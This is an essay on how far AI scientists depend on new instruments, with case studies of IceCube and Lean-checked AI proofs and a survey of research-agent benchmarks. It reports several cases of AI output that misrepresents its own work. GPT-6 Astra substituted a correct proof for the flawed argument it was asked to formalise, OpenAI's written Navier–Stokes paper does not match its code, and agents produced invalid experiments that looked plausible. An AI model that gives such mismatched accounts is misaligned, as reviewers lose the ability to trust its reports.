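Autonomous laboratories such as those at Chalmers and Ginkgo use equipment that companies already sell, but some discoveries required scientists to build a new instrument first. Einstein predicted gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, in 1916. Physicists first detected one in 2015, using a pair of detectors called LIGO. According to *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026), LIGO can measure a movement of one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. An AI scientist with Einstein's theory in 1916 would also have had to wait for such an instrument.

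The main argument for expecting delay even if AI becomes extremely intelligent is that thought alone can't supply observations that nobody can yet make. How much this matters depends on how many Nobel-level discoveries require new instruments, as the detection of gravitational waves did.

### What counts as depending on a tool

Alexander Krauss's *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) examines 761 major discoveries. Of these, 533 won Nobel Prizes, including the economics prize, between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that list the greatest scientists and their discoveries. For each discovery, Krauss checked the main publication and recorded whether the researchers had made observations, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis, or used a "sophisticated" method or instrument.

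All of the discoveries were made using a sophisticated method or instrument. But Krauss's definition covers anything shareable that extends the mind or the senses, including statistics and mathematics, so Roger Penrose's proof about black holes counts even though he needed no apparatus. Statistical methods were used in 62% of the discoveries. An AI scientist could meet this definition by doing a calculation, so the 100% figure doesn't show how long an AI scientist would have to wait for equipment.

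In *Discovery tools*, Krauss also finds that 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries (28%) were themselves methods or tools, such as the electron microscope. Some of these are ways of analysing data or designing a study, so the share for physical instruments must be smaller.

Between these two definitions is the one that matters most for AI, which covers discoveries that a new tool made possible. The publisher's description of Krauss's 2026 book, on Schweitzer Online, claims that this is true of all the major discoveries and that most now come within a few years of the tool. The shares for Nobel-winning discoveries vary accordingly:

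| What has to be true | Share |
|---|---|
| The discovery was itself a method or tool | 28% |
| The researchers ran an experiment, with any method or instrument | 82% |
| They made observations, with any method or instrument | 95% |
| They used any method or instrument, including mathematics | 100% |
| A new method or instrument made the discovery possible | 100%, by the publisher's account |

The last row is the hardest to check, because anyone who already knows that a discovery was important can usually find something new in the equipment used. Krauss counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool had been developed recently and the researchers were the first to apply it to their problem. In the ulcer case, Robin Warren's microscope was an old invention and his silver stain was decades old, but the flexible endoscopes that gave him good samples from living stomachs had only fairly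 recently come into wide use. One person might classify the discovery by the microscope and another by the endoscope.

The time between a tool's introduction and the discovery it makes possible also varies widely. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found the first planet around another Sun-like star in 1995, about two years after their spectrograph began work. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895 with a discharge tube, but physicists had been experimenting with similar tubes for about twenty years. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) uses both cases to argue that apparent luck usually follows a new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made the same finding. About one in six of the discoveries involved a reported moment of luck. Krauss is probably right that somebody else would eventually have found X-rays, but the twenty-year delay suggests that having the tool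 was not enough, and an observant AI might have shortened it.

Neither *Redefining the scientific method* nor *Discovery tools* compares the major discoveries with ordinary research, so neither shows how much a new tool raises the chance of a major discovery. Thousands of laboratories buy new spectrometers and make no major discovery. To measure the effect, a study would have to compare laboratories that had a new tool with others that worked on the same problems without it.

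Nobel prizes are not always easy to classify as awards for tools or for discoveries. The 2023 physics prize was clearly for a tool, since it went to three people "for experimental methods that generate attosecond pulses of light" (Gerhard (2023), in *Nobel Prize for Experiments With Light*). The 2026 medicine prize is harder to classify because it covered both light-gated channels and optogenetics, the method developed from them for switching nerve cells on and off (Hindustan Times, *Francis Halzen wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, 2026). Counting words in the citations does not settle how many prizes were for tools. Morán-Mirabal, in *Words for Nobel prizes*, found "discovery" or "discoveries" 63 times in the physics citations up to 2001 and "invention" only 11 times, but committees often wrote "method" or "development" instead.

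### Ideas or tools

Historians and scientists debated this long before Krauss's count. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described scientists as working within a shared set of ideas until too many results fail to fit and a new set replaces it. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the book had misled a generation. In a talk excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* (2022), he said that scientific revolutions are "more often driven by new tools than by new concepts". In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Dyson counted seven revolutions driven by concepts in five hundred years and about twenty driven by tools.

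Dyson's count would make tools responsible for roughly three quarters of scientific revolutions, but the figure depends on his own list, which credits Sigmund Freud with one. He also unfairly said that Kuhn based his idea on quantum mechanics alone. Kuhn wrote at length about Copernicus and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, and discussed how Röntgen's apparatus produced an unexpected result.

In *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of the detectors used in particle physics, the historian Peter Galison argues that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own traditions, which rarely break at the same moment. Physicists usually keep their detectors when they change their theory, and a new detector doesn't make them throw out the theory. People often put Galison on Dyson's side, but his view is different, because on his account it makes little sense to ask which of the three drives the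 others.

Kuhn made another distinction that is more useful here, between discoveries that theory had predicted and those that nobody expected. Schindler, in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, finds that 53 years of physics prizes fit this distinction. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) divides the physics prizes more finely, into new theories, surprising experiments, experiments that favour one theory over another, and techniques that later work builds on. A brilliant AI could produce a new theory on its own. It could also predict the result of an experiment, but testing that prediction would still require the instrument, as it did for Einstein.

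### Catching neutrinos at the South Pole

The 2026 physics prize shows how scientists spend their time when they have to build the instrument. Francis Halzen of the University of Wisconsin–Madison won it for his part in the IceCube Neutrino Observatory and the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from far outside the solar system. Neutrinos are particles with no electric charge and almost no mass. Magnetic fields don't bend their paths, so their direction reveals their source, such as the surroundings of a giant black hole. They also pass through nearly everything, so they are very hard to detect.

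In 1988 Halzen and John Learned proposed using the Antarctic ice sheet as a neutrino detector. When a neutrino hits an atomic nucleus in the ice, it can produce a charged particle that gives off faint blue light. Light sensors frozen into the ice record the flash, and physicists work out the neutrino's direction from the pattern of light. Halzen later recalled that building the detector had once been just a "cute" idea, according to APS Physics' *Prof. Francis Halzen honored with the 2026 APS Medal*.

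The first sensors gave poor results because air bubbles in the upper ice scattered the light. The Indian Express' *What the 2026 Physics Nobel winner has done* (2026) explains that the ice below 1,400 metres was so clear that light could travel 300 metres before being absorbed. The first full detector, AMANDA, worked but was too small. Its successor, IceCube, has 5,160 sensors on 86 cables in a cubic kilometre of ice, and crews could install them only between November and February.

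| Years | What happened | What better reasoning might have saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to mid-1990s | Proposal, first tests, trouble with bubbles | Two or three years, by going deeper at once |
| Mid-1990s to 2004 | AMANDA works but is too small | Several years, if anyone had paid for a bigger detector first |
| 2005 to 2011 | Crews drill and fill the holes for IceCube | Very little |
| 2011 to 2013 | The team finds the first strong evidence | Months |
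| 2013 to 2026 | More data, likely sources, the prize | Little of the time spent collecting data |

Glaciologists already knew from ice cores that air bubbles disappear under enough pressure, so a well-read AI might have advised drilling deeper from the start. But it could not have known how clear the deep ice at the South Pole was, because nobody had measured it. It might also have calculated that AMANDA would be too small. But building AMANDA showed that the drill and the sensors worked, and without that evidence it would have been hard to persuade anyone to fund IceCube, which cost roughly $280 million.

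Drilling the holes took seven Antarctic summers. If someone in 1988 had known everything that physicists knew in 2013, getting the first evidence would probably still have taken about ten years, rather than 25, including time to develop the drill and collect data. An AI that knew only what people knew in 1988 would have saved less time. More money could also have saved some time by paying for a second drill.

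Clever analysis could not have replaced the larger detector, IceCube. The evidence in 2013 came from 28 events in about two years of data. AMANDA enclosed about a sixtieth as much ice, so by volume alone it would have needed more than a century to detect as many. IceCube registers over a hundred million particles from the atmosphere every day, so physicists had to pick those 28 events out of more than 60 billion. Better software could help with that search, but only once the detector was running.

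### Apparatus designed by software

An AI scientist would not have to wait for people to invent its instruments if it could design them itself, and software has already done this in one part of physics. As a student in Vienna, Mario Krenn belonged to a group that wanted to link three photons, or particles of light, so that each could be in any of three states and all three would always match. Physicists write the combined state like this:

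|ψ⟩ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩) / √3

Nobody in the group could find an arrangement of lasers, crystals and mirrors that would produce the state. Krenn described the available parts mathematically and spent a few hours writing a program to search through combinations. By the next morning the computer had found one that met the criteria, he recalls in stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor*. He and his colleagues published the program, called Melvin, in 2016. In 2018 Manuel Erhard, Krenn and others reported that they had built an apparatus based on a design the program had found and produced the state.

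The design worked, although building it took far longer than finding it. Melvin searched systematically instead of generating text like a chatbot, and Krenn calls the task a huge optimisation problem. People chose the goal, the parts and the test of success, so Melvin is at about Level 1 on Ross King's scale.

Physicists have since used similar methods to design particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors. A September 2026 review in *Nature* found that the designs often match or beat those of specialists and that laboratories have built some of them, according to Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*. Others may be impossible to manufacture or too sensitive to small flaws. Philipp Haslinger, who runs an electron microscopy centre in Vienna, thinks such software can find microscope designs that people would probably never have thought of,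 because they have little intuition about quantum effects (Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial supera a científicos en el diseño de experimentos* (2026)).

This method needs a reliable simulation of how the parts behave, which is realistic for lasers and mirrors because their physics is well understood. But anyone simulating the South Pole in 1988 would have had to guess how clear the deep ice was.

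Krauss's history of toolmaking is more encouraging for AI than his emphasis on instruments suggests. He estimates that six of the ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. One of the six was PCR, the method for copying DNA. Kary Mullis developed it in the 1980s with a few standard reagents and a source of heat, but Kjell Kleppe and colleagues had described the basic idea in 1971. Other biologists could have tried it in the years between if they had seen why it mattered, so a better thinker might have avoided most of the delay.

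Scientists can also borrow a tool from another field. Medical researchers ran an influential randomised trial in 1948, but according to Krauss, economists did not take up the method seriously until the early 2000s. An AI model trained on both literatures could have suggested it much sooner, although economists would still have had to be willing to use it. A *Nature* review of *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, listed on Krauss's page for the book (Krauss, 2026), argues that AI is most useful as a designer of new tools.

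However, the cheap tools on Krauss's list date from 1912 to 1985, and his figures cover only the first working versions. Ernest Lawrence's first particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, while the largest today costs billions. In astronomy, *Big and Small* (2010) plots ten Nobel-winning discoveries and finds that large facilities have become more important over time, although its author judged their scale subjectively. If few cheap tools are left to invent, AI will more often design instruments that take years to build. Biology may be different, since a new method there can still be a molecule that a laboratory makes in a few weeks.

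### Old data and new ways of reading it

AI can also make discoveries with existing instruments. Requarth is sceptical, because major discoveries often come with new views of nature rather than from better analysis of existing data. Röntgen's discovery of X-rays fits that description, but IceCube is a good counterexample. In 2023 its physicists reported high-energy neutrinos from the Milky Way after using neural networks to search ten years of data. The networks let them keep more than ten times as many events and made the search about three times as sensitive.

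In a search like this, sensitivity grows roughly with the square root of the observing time:

sensitivity ∝ √time

IceCube would have needed nine times as much data, or about ninety years' worth, to achieve a threefold improvement through longer observation alone. Software achieved it without any new drilling. But physicists already suspected that the Milky Way produced neutrinos, and no analysis could have found them in 2003, before IceCube existed.

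AI can be the new instrument, as AlphaFold was. Krauss treats AI and machine learning as scientific methods in their own right. If he is right that discoveries tend to follow new tools, the spread of AI should lead to a burst of discoveries. These would probably come first in fields where people have already collected good data with other instruments, as they had for protein shapes.

### What the historical share can predict

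These percentages describe the mix of past discoveries, not how quickly each kind can be made, so they don't set a limit on what AI can do. Krauss finds that about 5% of Nobel-winning discoveries needed neither observation nor experiment, which is roughly 27 in 122 years, or one every four or five years. If AI made this kind of work twenty times as productive, it would yield more than four such discoveries a year without new equipment. The share that depended on observation would then fall sharply, even if observers worked as fast as before.

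The past shares also reflect what people found easy. Human scientists can read only a small part of the literature, so they may have needed new instruments to notice things already in existing data. Alternatively, they may have found nearly everything important in those data. Nobody knows which, but laboratories could test this by giving AI systems large archives of old measurements and checking surprising results with new experiments.

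This history constrains forecasts for the next few years. Sam Rodriques expects a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, and an instrument like IceCube would not be ready by then even if construction began today. Such a discovery would have to come from theory, from instruments that already exist or are nearly finished, or from a new tool that someone can build cheaply. In the fields he favours, new materials and diseases such as Parkinson's, much of the laboratory equipment needed already exists.

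## Verification, and why mathematics may come first

Mathematicians do not need large physical experiments, and a computer can often check a finished proof within hours, so AI might do important work in mathematics before it does so in other fields. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their employees claimed full or partial solutions to three of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million for a solution to each of these famous problems.

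### What it costs to find the true results

AI systems produce possible results much faster than anyone can check them. The yeast software at Chalmers generated 1,933 hypotheses, and the laboratory checked nine. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes this as a change in the economics of science, because agents have made ideas easy to generate while testing them is still slow and expensive.

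Suppose a system proposes 10,000 claims, of which 1% are true. A laboratory test costs $1,000, detects 80% of the true claims and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. A proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, never passes a false statement. But the system manages to write a formal proof for only half of the true claims, and each attempt uses $10 of computing. These numbers are invented, but they show how different the two situations are:

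| | One laboratory test | Three laboratory tests in a row | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass | 80 | 51 | 50 |
| False claims that pass | 495 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of passes that are true | 14% | 98% | 100% |
| Total cost | $10 million | $10.7 million | $100,000 |
| Cost per true claim found | $125,000 | $208,000 | $2,000 |

After one laboratory test, the lucky false claims outnumber the true ones by six to one. Testing the survivors twice more removes nearly all of the false claims, but it also loses many true ones. In general, if p is the share of claims that are true, s is the chance that a true claim passes and f is the chance that a false one does, then

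share of passes that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A proof assistant makes f almost zero, so the share stays close to 100% however small p is. A system that checks its work this way can make thousands of bad guesses for every good one and still be useful. In a laboratory, testing the bad guesses uses up most of the budget.

### How a language model works with Lean

Lean is the proof assistant used in most recent AI results. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean's language, and the model then writes a proof. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects it and returns an error message, which the model uses to try again.

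*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A careless proof might factor the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Lean would reject this step because multiplying it out gives x³ + x² − x − 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative for these values of x, so the theorem is true.

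Nobody has to trust the model for this to work, because a simple program can check each step. This was already possible in 1996, when William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture. Language models can now turn an ordinary mathematical argument into formal code, which used to take people a great deal of time. GPT-6 Astra did this in 17 hours for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lean lets users skip a step by writing "sorry" or add their own assumptions, so anyone relying on a proof has to check that it contains neither.

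### What a formal check leaves open

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem. Small differences between the two can matter. For example, Lean gives 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, so "a − b is never negative" is a theorem about natural numbers in Lean, although 2 − 3 is −1 on paper.

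This is manageable when people have set the problem, because experts need to check only one statement however many proofs the system tries. It gets harder as the system chooses more of its own theorems, because experts must check the statement of each one. In the example above, suppose that 1% of the 9,900 false claims are mistranslated into true statements. Lean would then approve 99 of them alongside the 50 true claims, and about two thirds of the "proved" results would not match the system's claims.

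The written explanation may also differ from the formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument for the wrong factorisation above into Lean. It instead produced a correct proof with the right factors, so a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have thought the original argument was sound. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the written paper estimates how rough one function can be using four extra derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs five. At another, the paper and the code derive different bounds by different arguments.

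Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so experts can still compare one particular statement with one particular piece of code. In practice, anyone who wants to use the methods in a written proof has to read it as carefully as any other proof.

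Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or worth knowing, or help anyone understand it. Journals have traditionally dealt with these questions together, because a referee had to understand a proof to check it. The mathematician Terence Tao now wants journals and universities to give more credit to people who explain results that AI finds, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*.

### The record in mathematics

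People posed nearly all of the best-known problems that AI is claimed to have solved. The table shows the situation at the beginning of December 2026.

| Claim | Who posed the problem | What Lean checked | What outsiders concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, GPT-5, October 2025 | Paul Erdős | Not relevant | The solutions were already published |
| Nine Erdős problems, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Paul Erdős | The proofs | IO+ reports them as solved |
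| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, OpenAI, September 2026 | Clay Institute's version of a much older question | A proof, but not quite the written one | Probably correct |
| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI, October 2026 | Mostly earlier mathematicians | Many, but not all | No overall verdict; complaints that they are unreadable |
| Yang–Mills existence, OpenAI, October 2026 | Clay Institute | The proof | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI were satisfied |
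| Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge and Claude, November 2026 | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | The proof | Very probably correct |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November 2026 | Clay Institute | Not everything is public yet | Unchecked |

The record began in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who tracks these problems on a website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Ha (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*. When Bloom lists a problem as open, he means only that he does not know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers, which was useful but not a discovery.

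Google DeepMind's nine solutions were different because its system wrote new proofs and checked them in Lean. Two of the problems had been open for 56 years, according to IO+, though a problem can stay open that long because few people try it, not necessarily because it is hard. Another Google system, Aletheia, entered First Proof, a February 2026 contest of ten research problems that mathematicians had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. It solved six in a week, the best result. Aletheia uses a second model to check its arguments in ordinary language, which works for mathematics that nobody can yet put into Lean but gives less certainty than a Lean check.

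The Navier–Stokes result is much more important. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem allows four answers. A and B are that the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force, while C and D are that it can break down, perhaps under a smooth force.

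OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

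OpenAI's staff directed much of this work, though the agents seem to have found the mathematics themselves. The staff chose the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them, and assigned different statements to different groups of agents. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to pass the best ideas from one group to the next.

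Other mathematicians had already made progress. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, of Anthropic, had built on an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. With the help of language models, they proved a breakdown for the simpler equations in August. OpenAI says its agents did not see this work and that the proofs differ significantly, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

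Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that the proof, if it held up, would be by far the most important an AI model had produced. The Lean files are public, so anyone can run the check without trusting OpenAI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains. Even Anders Hansen, one of the mathematicians who found the mismatches, thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

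The later claims are harder to assess. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, headed his blog post on the release "Slopocalypse" (Woit (2026), in *AI and Chiral Fermions*). An expert who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost fourteen years to read them all. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

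OpenAI's Yang–Mills result is an example of a proof for which people checked only the statement. Yang–Mills theory describes the forces between subatomic particles, and the Clay problem asks for a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists took about two weeks to confirm that the roughly million-line Lean code addressed the right question. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, called the result a "very important milestone" but did not expect it to change how physicists work.

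Alpöge does not fully understand his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. He wrote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. The newspaper's other article says that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the formal statement matched the original problem. Both accounts can be true, because running the code does not check that match.

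Mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Its nearest equivalents are the Fields Medal, awarded every four years to mathematicians no older than 40, and the Abel Prize, which usually recognises a lifetime of work. Both honour people rather than theorems. The Clay prize is for a single result, but the solution must appear in an approved publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. No AI result from 2026 could therefore qualify before late 2028. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

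If mathematics is comparable to the Nobel sciences, the Navier–Stokes proof could reasonably be called a Nobel-level discovery, and AI has already contributed to one. The discovery would not count as strictly autonomous, because people chose the question, which the Clay Institute had publicized for 26 years.

### Quantum gravity and other theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists work largely with mathematics, so AI might succeed there next. In early 2026 Andrew Strominger of Harvard brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He had chosen one that his own group had failed to solve but that he could state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*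 (2026). In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

The week of checking was necessary. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude for a research project, found it sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy (Schwartz, *Vibe physics*). Peer review does not always catch the mistakes. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued that a published paper whose main idea came from GPT-5 gave the wrong answer to a question whose answer physicists had known for 35 years (writing as superposer, *We are in the era of Science Slop*, 2025).

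Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's preprint of November 2026 is far more ambitious. Physicists describe gravity with general relativity and everything else with quantum mechanics, and for about a century they have failed to combine the two. The usual method adds small quantum ripples to a fixed spacetime. It works at low energies, but more precise calculations produce infinities that nobody can remove.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts with a limited region instead. Imagine a flash of light spreading outwards from one event, and light converging on a later event. Together they enclose a region called a causal diamond. Chandrasekaran solves some of Einstein's equations on its boundary and only then applies the rules of quantum mechanics, so he does not have to assume a fixed spacetime inside. He says this gives a finite answer for the creation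 and destruction of a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion gives an infinity. He also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole,

S = A/4

where A is the area of the black hole's horizon in the smallest natural units. He obtains a known correction to that formula as well.

Chandrasekaran works at both OpenAI and Stanford, and OpenAI supplied the computing. He used about 400 million tokens, or chunks of text, with GPT-6 Astra, a small fraction of the 130 billion that the Navier–Stokes agents generated. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports a talk in which he said that he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while agents calculate and look for alternatives. He added that human judgement is especially important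 where formal tools cannot check the result.

They cannot check most of this one. The theory covers only empty space and makes no prediction that anyone can now measure. According to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, a footnote in the preprint acknowledges that one step in the argument about what happens inside the diamond is plausible but unproven. A critic quoted by iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) objects that Chandrasekaran takes a basic symmetry of general relativity as an axiom without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. Lean could verify everything that follows from those axioms, but not whether the axioms hold in nature.

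Oppenheim judged that the preprint does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten problems with it. Woit dismissed it as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI. He said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims and none had been confirmed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports both reactions, along with a more favorable one from the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who noted that the calculations would once have taken years.

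Oppenheim supports a rival theory, and a list of faults from Claude needs checking as much as a proof from Astra does, but his objections still deserve an answer. Woit's argument is about the low odds that such a theory is right, rather than its content. Suppose one in a thousand such theories is right, and one in twenty of the wrong ones reproduces the known results. By the formula given earlier, a theory that passes this test has only a 2% chance of being right. The test is also weaker when the author knows the answers beforehand and can keep revising the theory until it produces them. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) contrasts explaining a known fact with predicting a new one, as Einstein did when he calculated how much the Sun would bend starlight. Chandrasekaran's theory has no such prediction yet, so physicists will have to judge it mainly by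 reading it.

Woit found one physics project that used AI more interesting than the mass of manuscripts, and saw that much more human effort had gone into it. In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used Astra to extend a method for putting part of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a firm mathematical footing. Astra also ran checks, some of them in Lean. But Woit doubted that the work would lead anywhere, because physicists had abandoned the approach for good reasons, which would still apply even if every line were correct.

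### Does success in mathematics carry over to the laboratory?

Luong calls mathematics "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science". The best reason to agree is that the successful systems are general language models, unlike the chess programs of the 1990s. A model that can keep a long proof consistent may also be better at spotting a flaw in a clinical trial. Methods developed for mathematics, such as having thousands of agents share partial results, could work in biology too.

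Google's co-scientist offers some direct evidence. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to the co-scientist, and two days later it gave five possible explanations, with theirs ranked first. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. Two of the three drugs the co-scientist suggested worked in human liver cells, while neither of the two he chose did.

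Peltz's comparison is less impressive than it looks. If two of the five drugs were bound to work, a random split would have put both in the co-scientist's group 30% of the time. Google DeepMind also chose which cases to publicize. Penadés's case is more striking because the answer was specific and unpublished, though he had already identified the problem and knew that it had a solution.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to laboratory science, because mathematics lacks most of what makes laboratory work difficult. The Clay Institute stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly, and it could be solved by reasoning alone. A biologist's question is often vague, and answering it may require facts about a cell that nobody has examined. Zitnik points out that biomedical tests are also slow and give only partial answers. Google DeepMind accepts that in most fields the gap between proposing ideas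 and testing them is widening.

Better reasoning could still save much laboratory work by improving the choice of claims to test. In the earlier example, raising the share of true claims from 1% to 10% would cut the cost of finding each true claim from $125,000 to $12,500, the same saving as cutting the cost of every experiment to a tenth.

But we cannot tell from the famous proofs whether AI has become that selective. Because a failed attempt at a proof uses so few resources, 10,000 agents can succeed even if nearly everything they try is wrong. A laboratory with money for ten experiments needs a system whose first ten suggestions are good. Claude's protein designs, of which 27% stuck to their targets, are therefore a better guide to how AI will do in a laboratory than the Navier–Stokes proof.

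## How close current systems come to doing whole research projects

AI can prove a famous theorem or design a working protein when people give it a well-defined problem. A research project also involves finding out what others have done, designing a test, running it, noticing what went wrong and drawing a conclusion that the results support. Most published scores measure only part of this work.

The broadest comparison is *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. It tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems, from finding papers to carrying out small computer science studies. Many of the agents were specialized and attempted only some of the tests.

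### Questions and single tasks

Answering questions is the easiest ability to measure. In one test, agents answered multiple-choice questions in biomedicine, each based on a paper they could search for. The best agent, built on GPT-5, got 83% right. An assistant this good would save a biologist many hours of searching the literature, but every answer in such a test is already in a published paper.

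Individual research tasks are harder for AI agents than short coding problems. GPT-5 solved 78% of short coding problems in data science, but scored only 41% when it had to get other researchers' poorly documented code running. No agent tested scored above 34% at working out which hypothesis a dataset supports. Newer models still struggle with some tasks of this kind. Of the 119 software problems from scientific work in *SWE-bench Science* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 71 and Claude Opus 5 failed 62.

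These scores help a laboratory decide which jobs to give an AI system. They do not measure whether the system can divide a project into jobs, or notice partway through that the result of one job has made the next pointless.

### Why success at single steps misleads

Scientific American reported that agents in the Allen Institute's study completed specific tasks about 70% of the time and whole projects 1% of the time. The paper's figures are slightly different. The best agents completed, on average, roughly 70% of the required steps within a project. The best result for whole projects was two out of 40 in an easier set and one out of 40 in a harder set.

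Bragg and colleagues explain the gap by compounding. If a project has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the failures are independent, then

chance that the whole project succeeds = pⁿ

Ten steps at 70% each give about 3%. Even at 90% each, they give only about 35%.

Failures are often not independent, though, so the success rate for single steps is a poor guide to the success rate for whole projects unless we also know how the failures are related. Suppose a project has ten steps and each fails 10% of the time. If the steps always fail together, because they all need the same dataset and it is sometimes unavailable, 90% of projects succeed. If instead exactly one step fails in every project, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, no project succeeds.

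A system can also catch its own mistakes. If it finds and fixes a share c of its failures, the chance becomes (p + (1 − p)c)ⁿ, which makes a big difference over ten steps:

| Success at each step | No failures fixed | Half fixed | Nine in ten fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 20% | 74% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% | 95% |

A mediocre agent that fixes nearly all its failures does better than a good one that fixes none. But some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. If a program crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes an experiment meant to compare four settings of a method, numbered 2 to 5. The code ran without trouble but used setting 2 every time, so the comparison was worthless, and nothing alerted the system to the mistake. *EXP-Bench* (2025) likewise found that agents left out parts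 of a method that the experiment needed to be valid, even though their work looked plausible.

### Tests of whole projects

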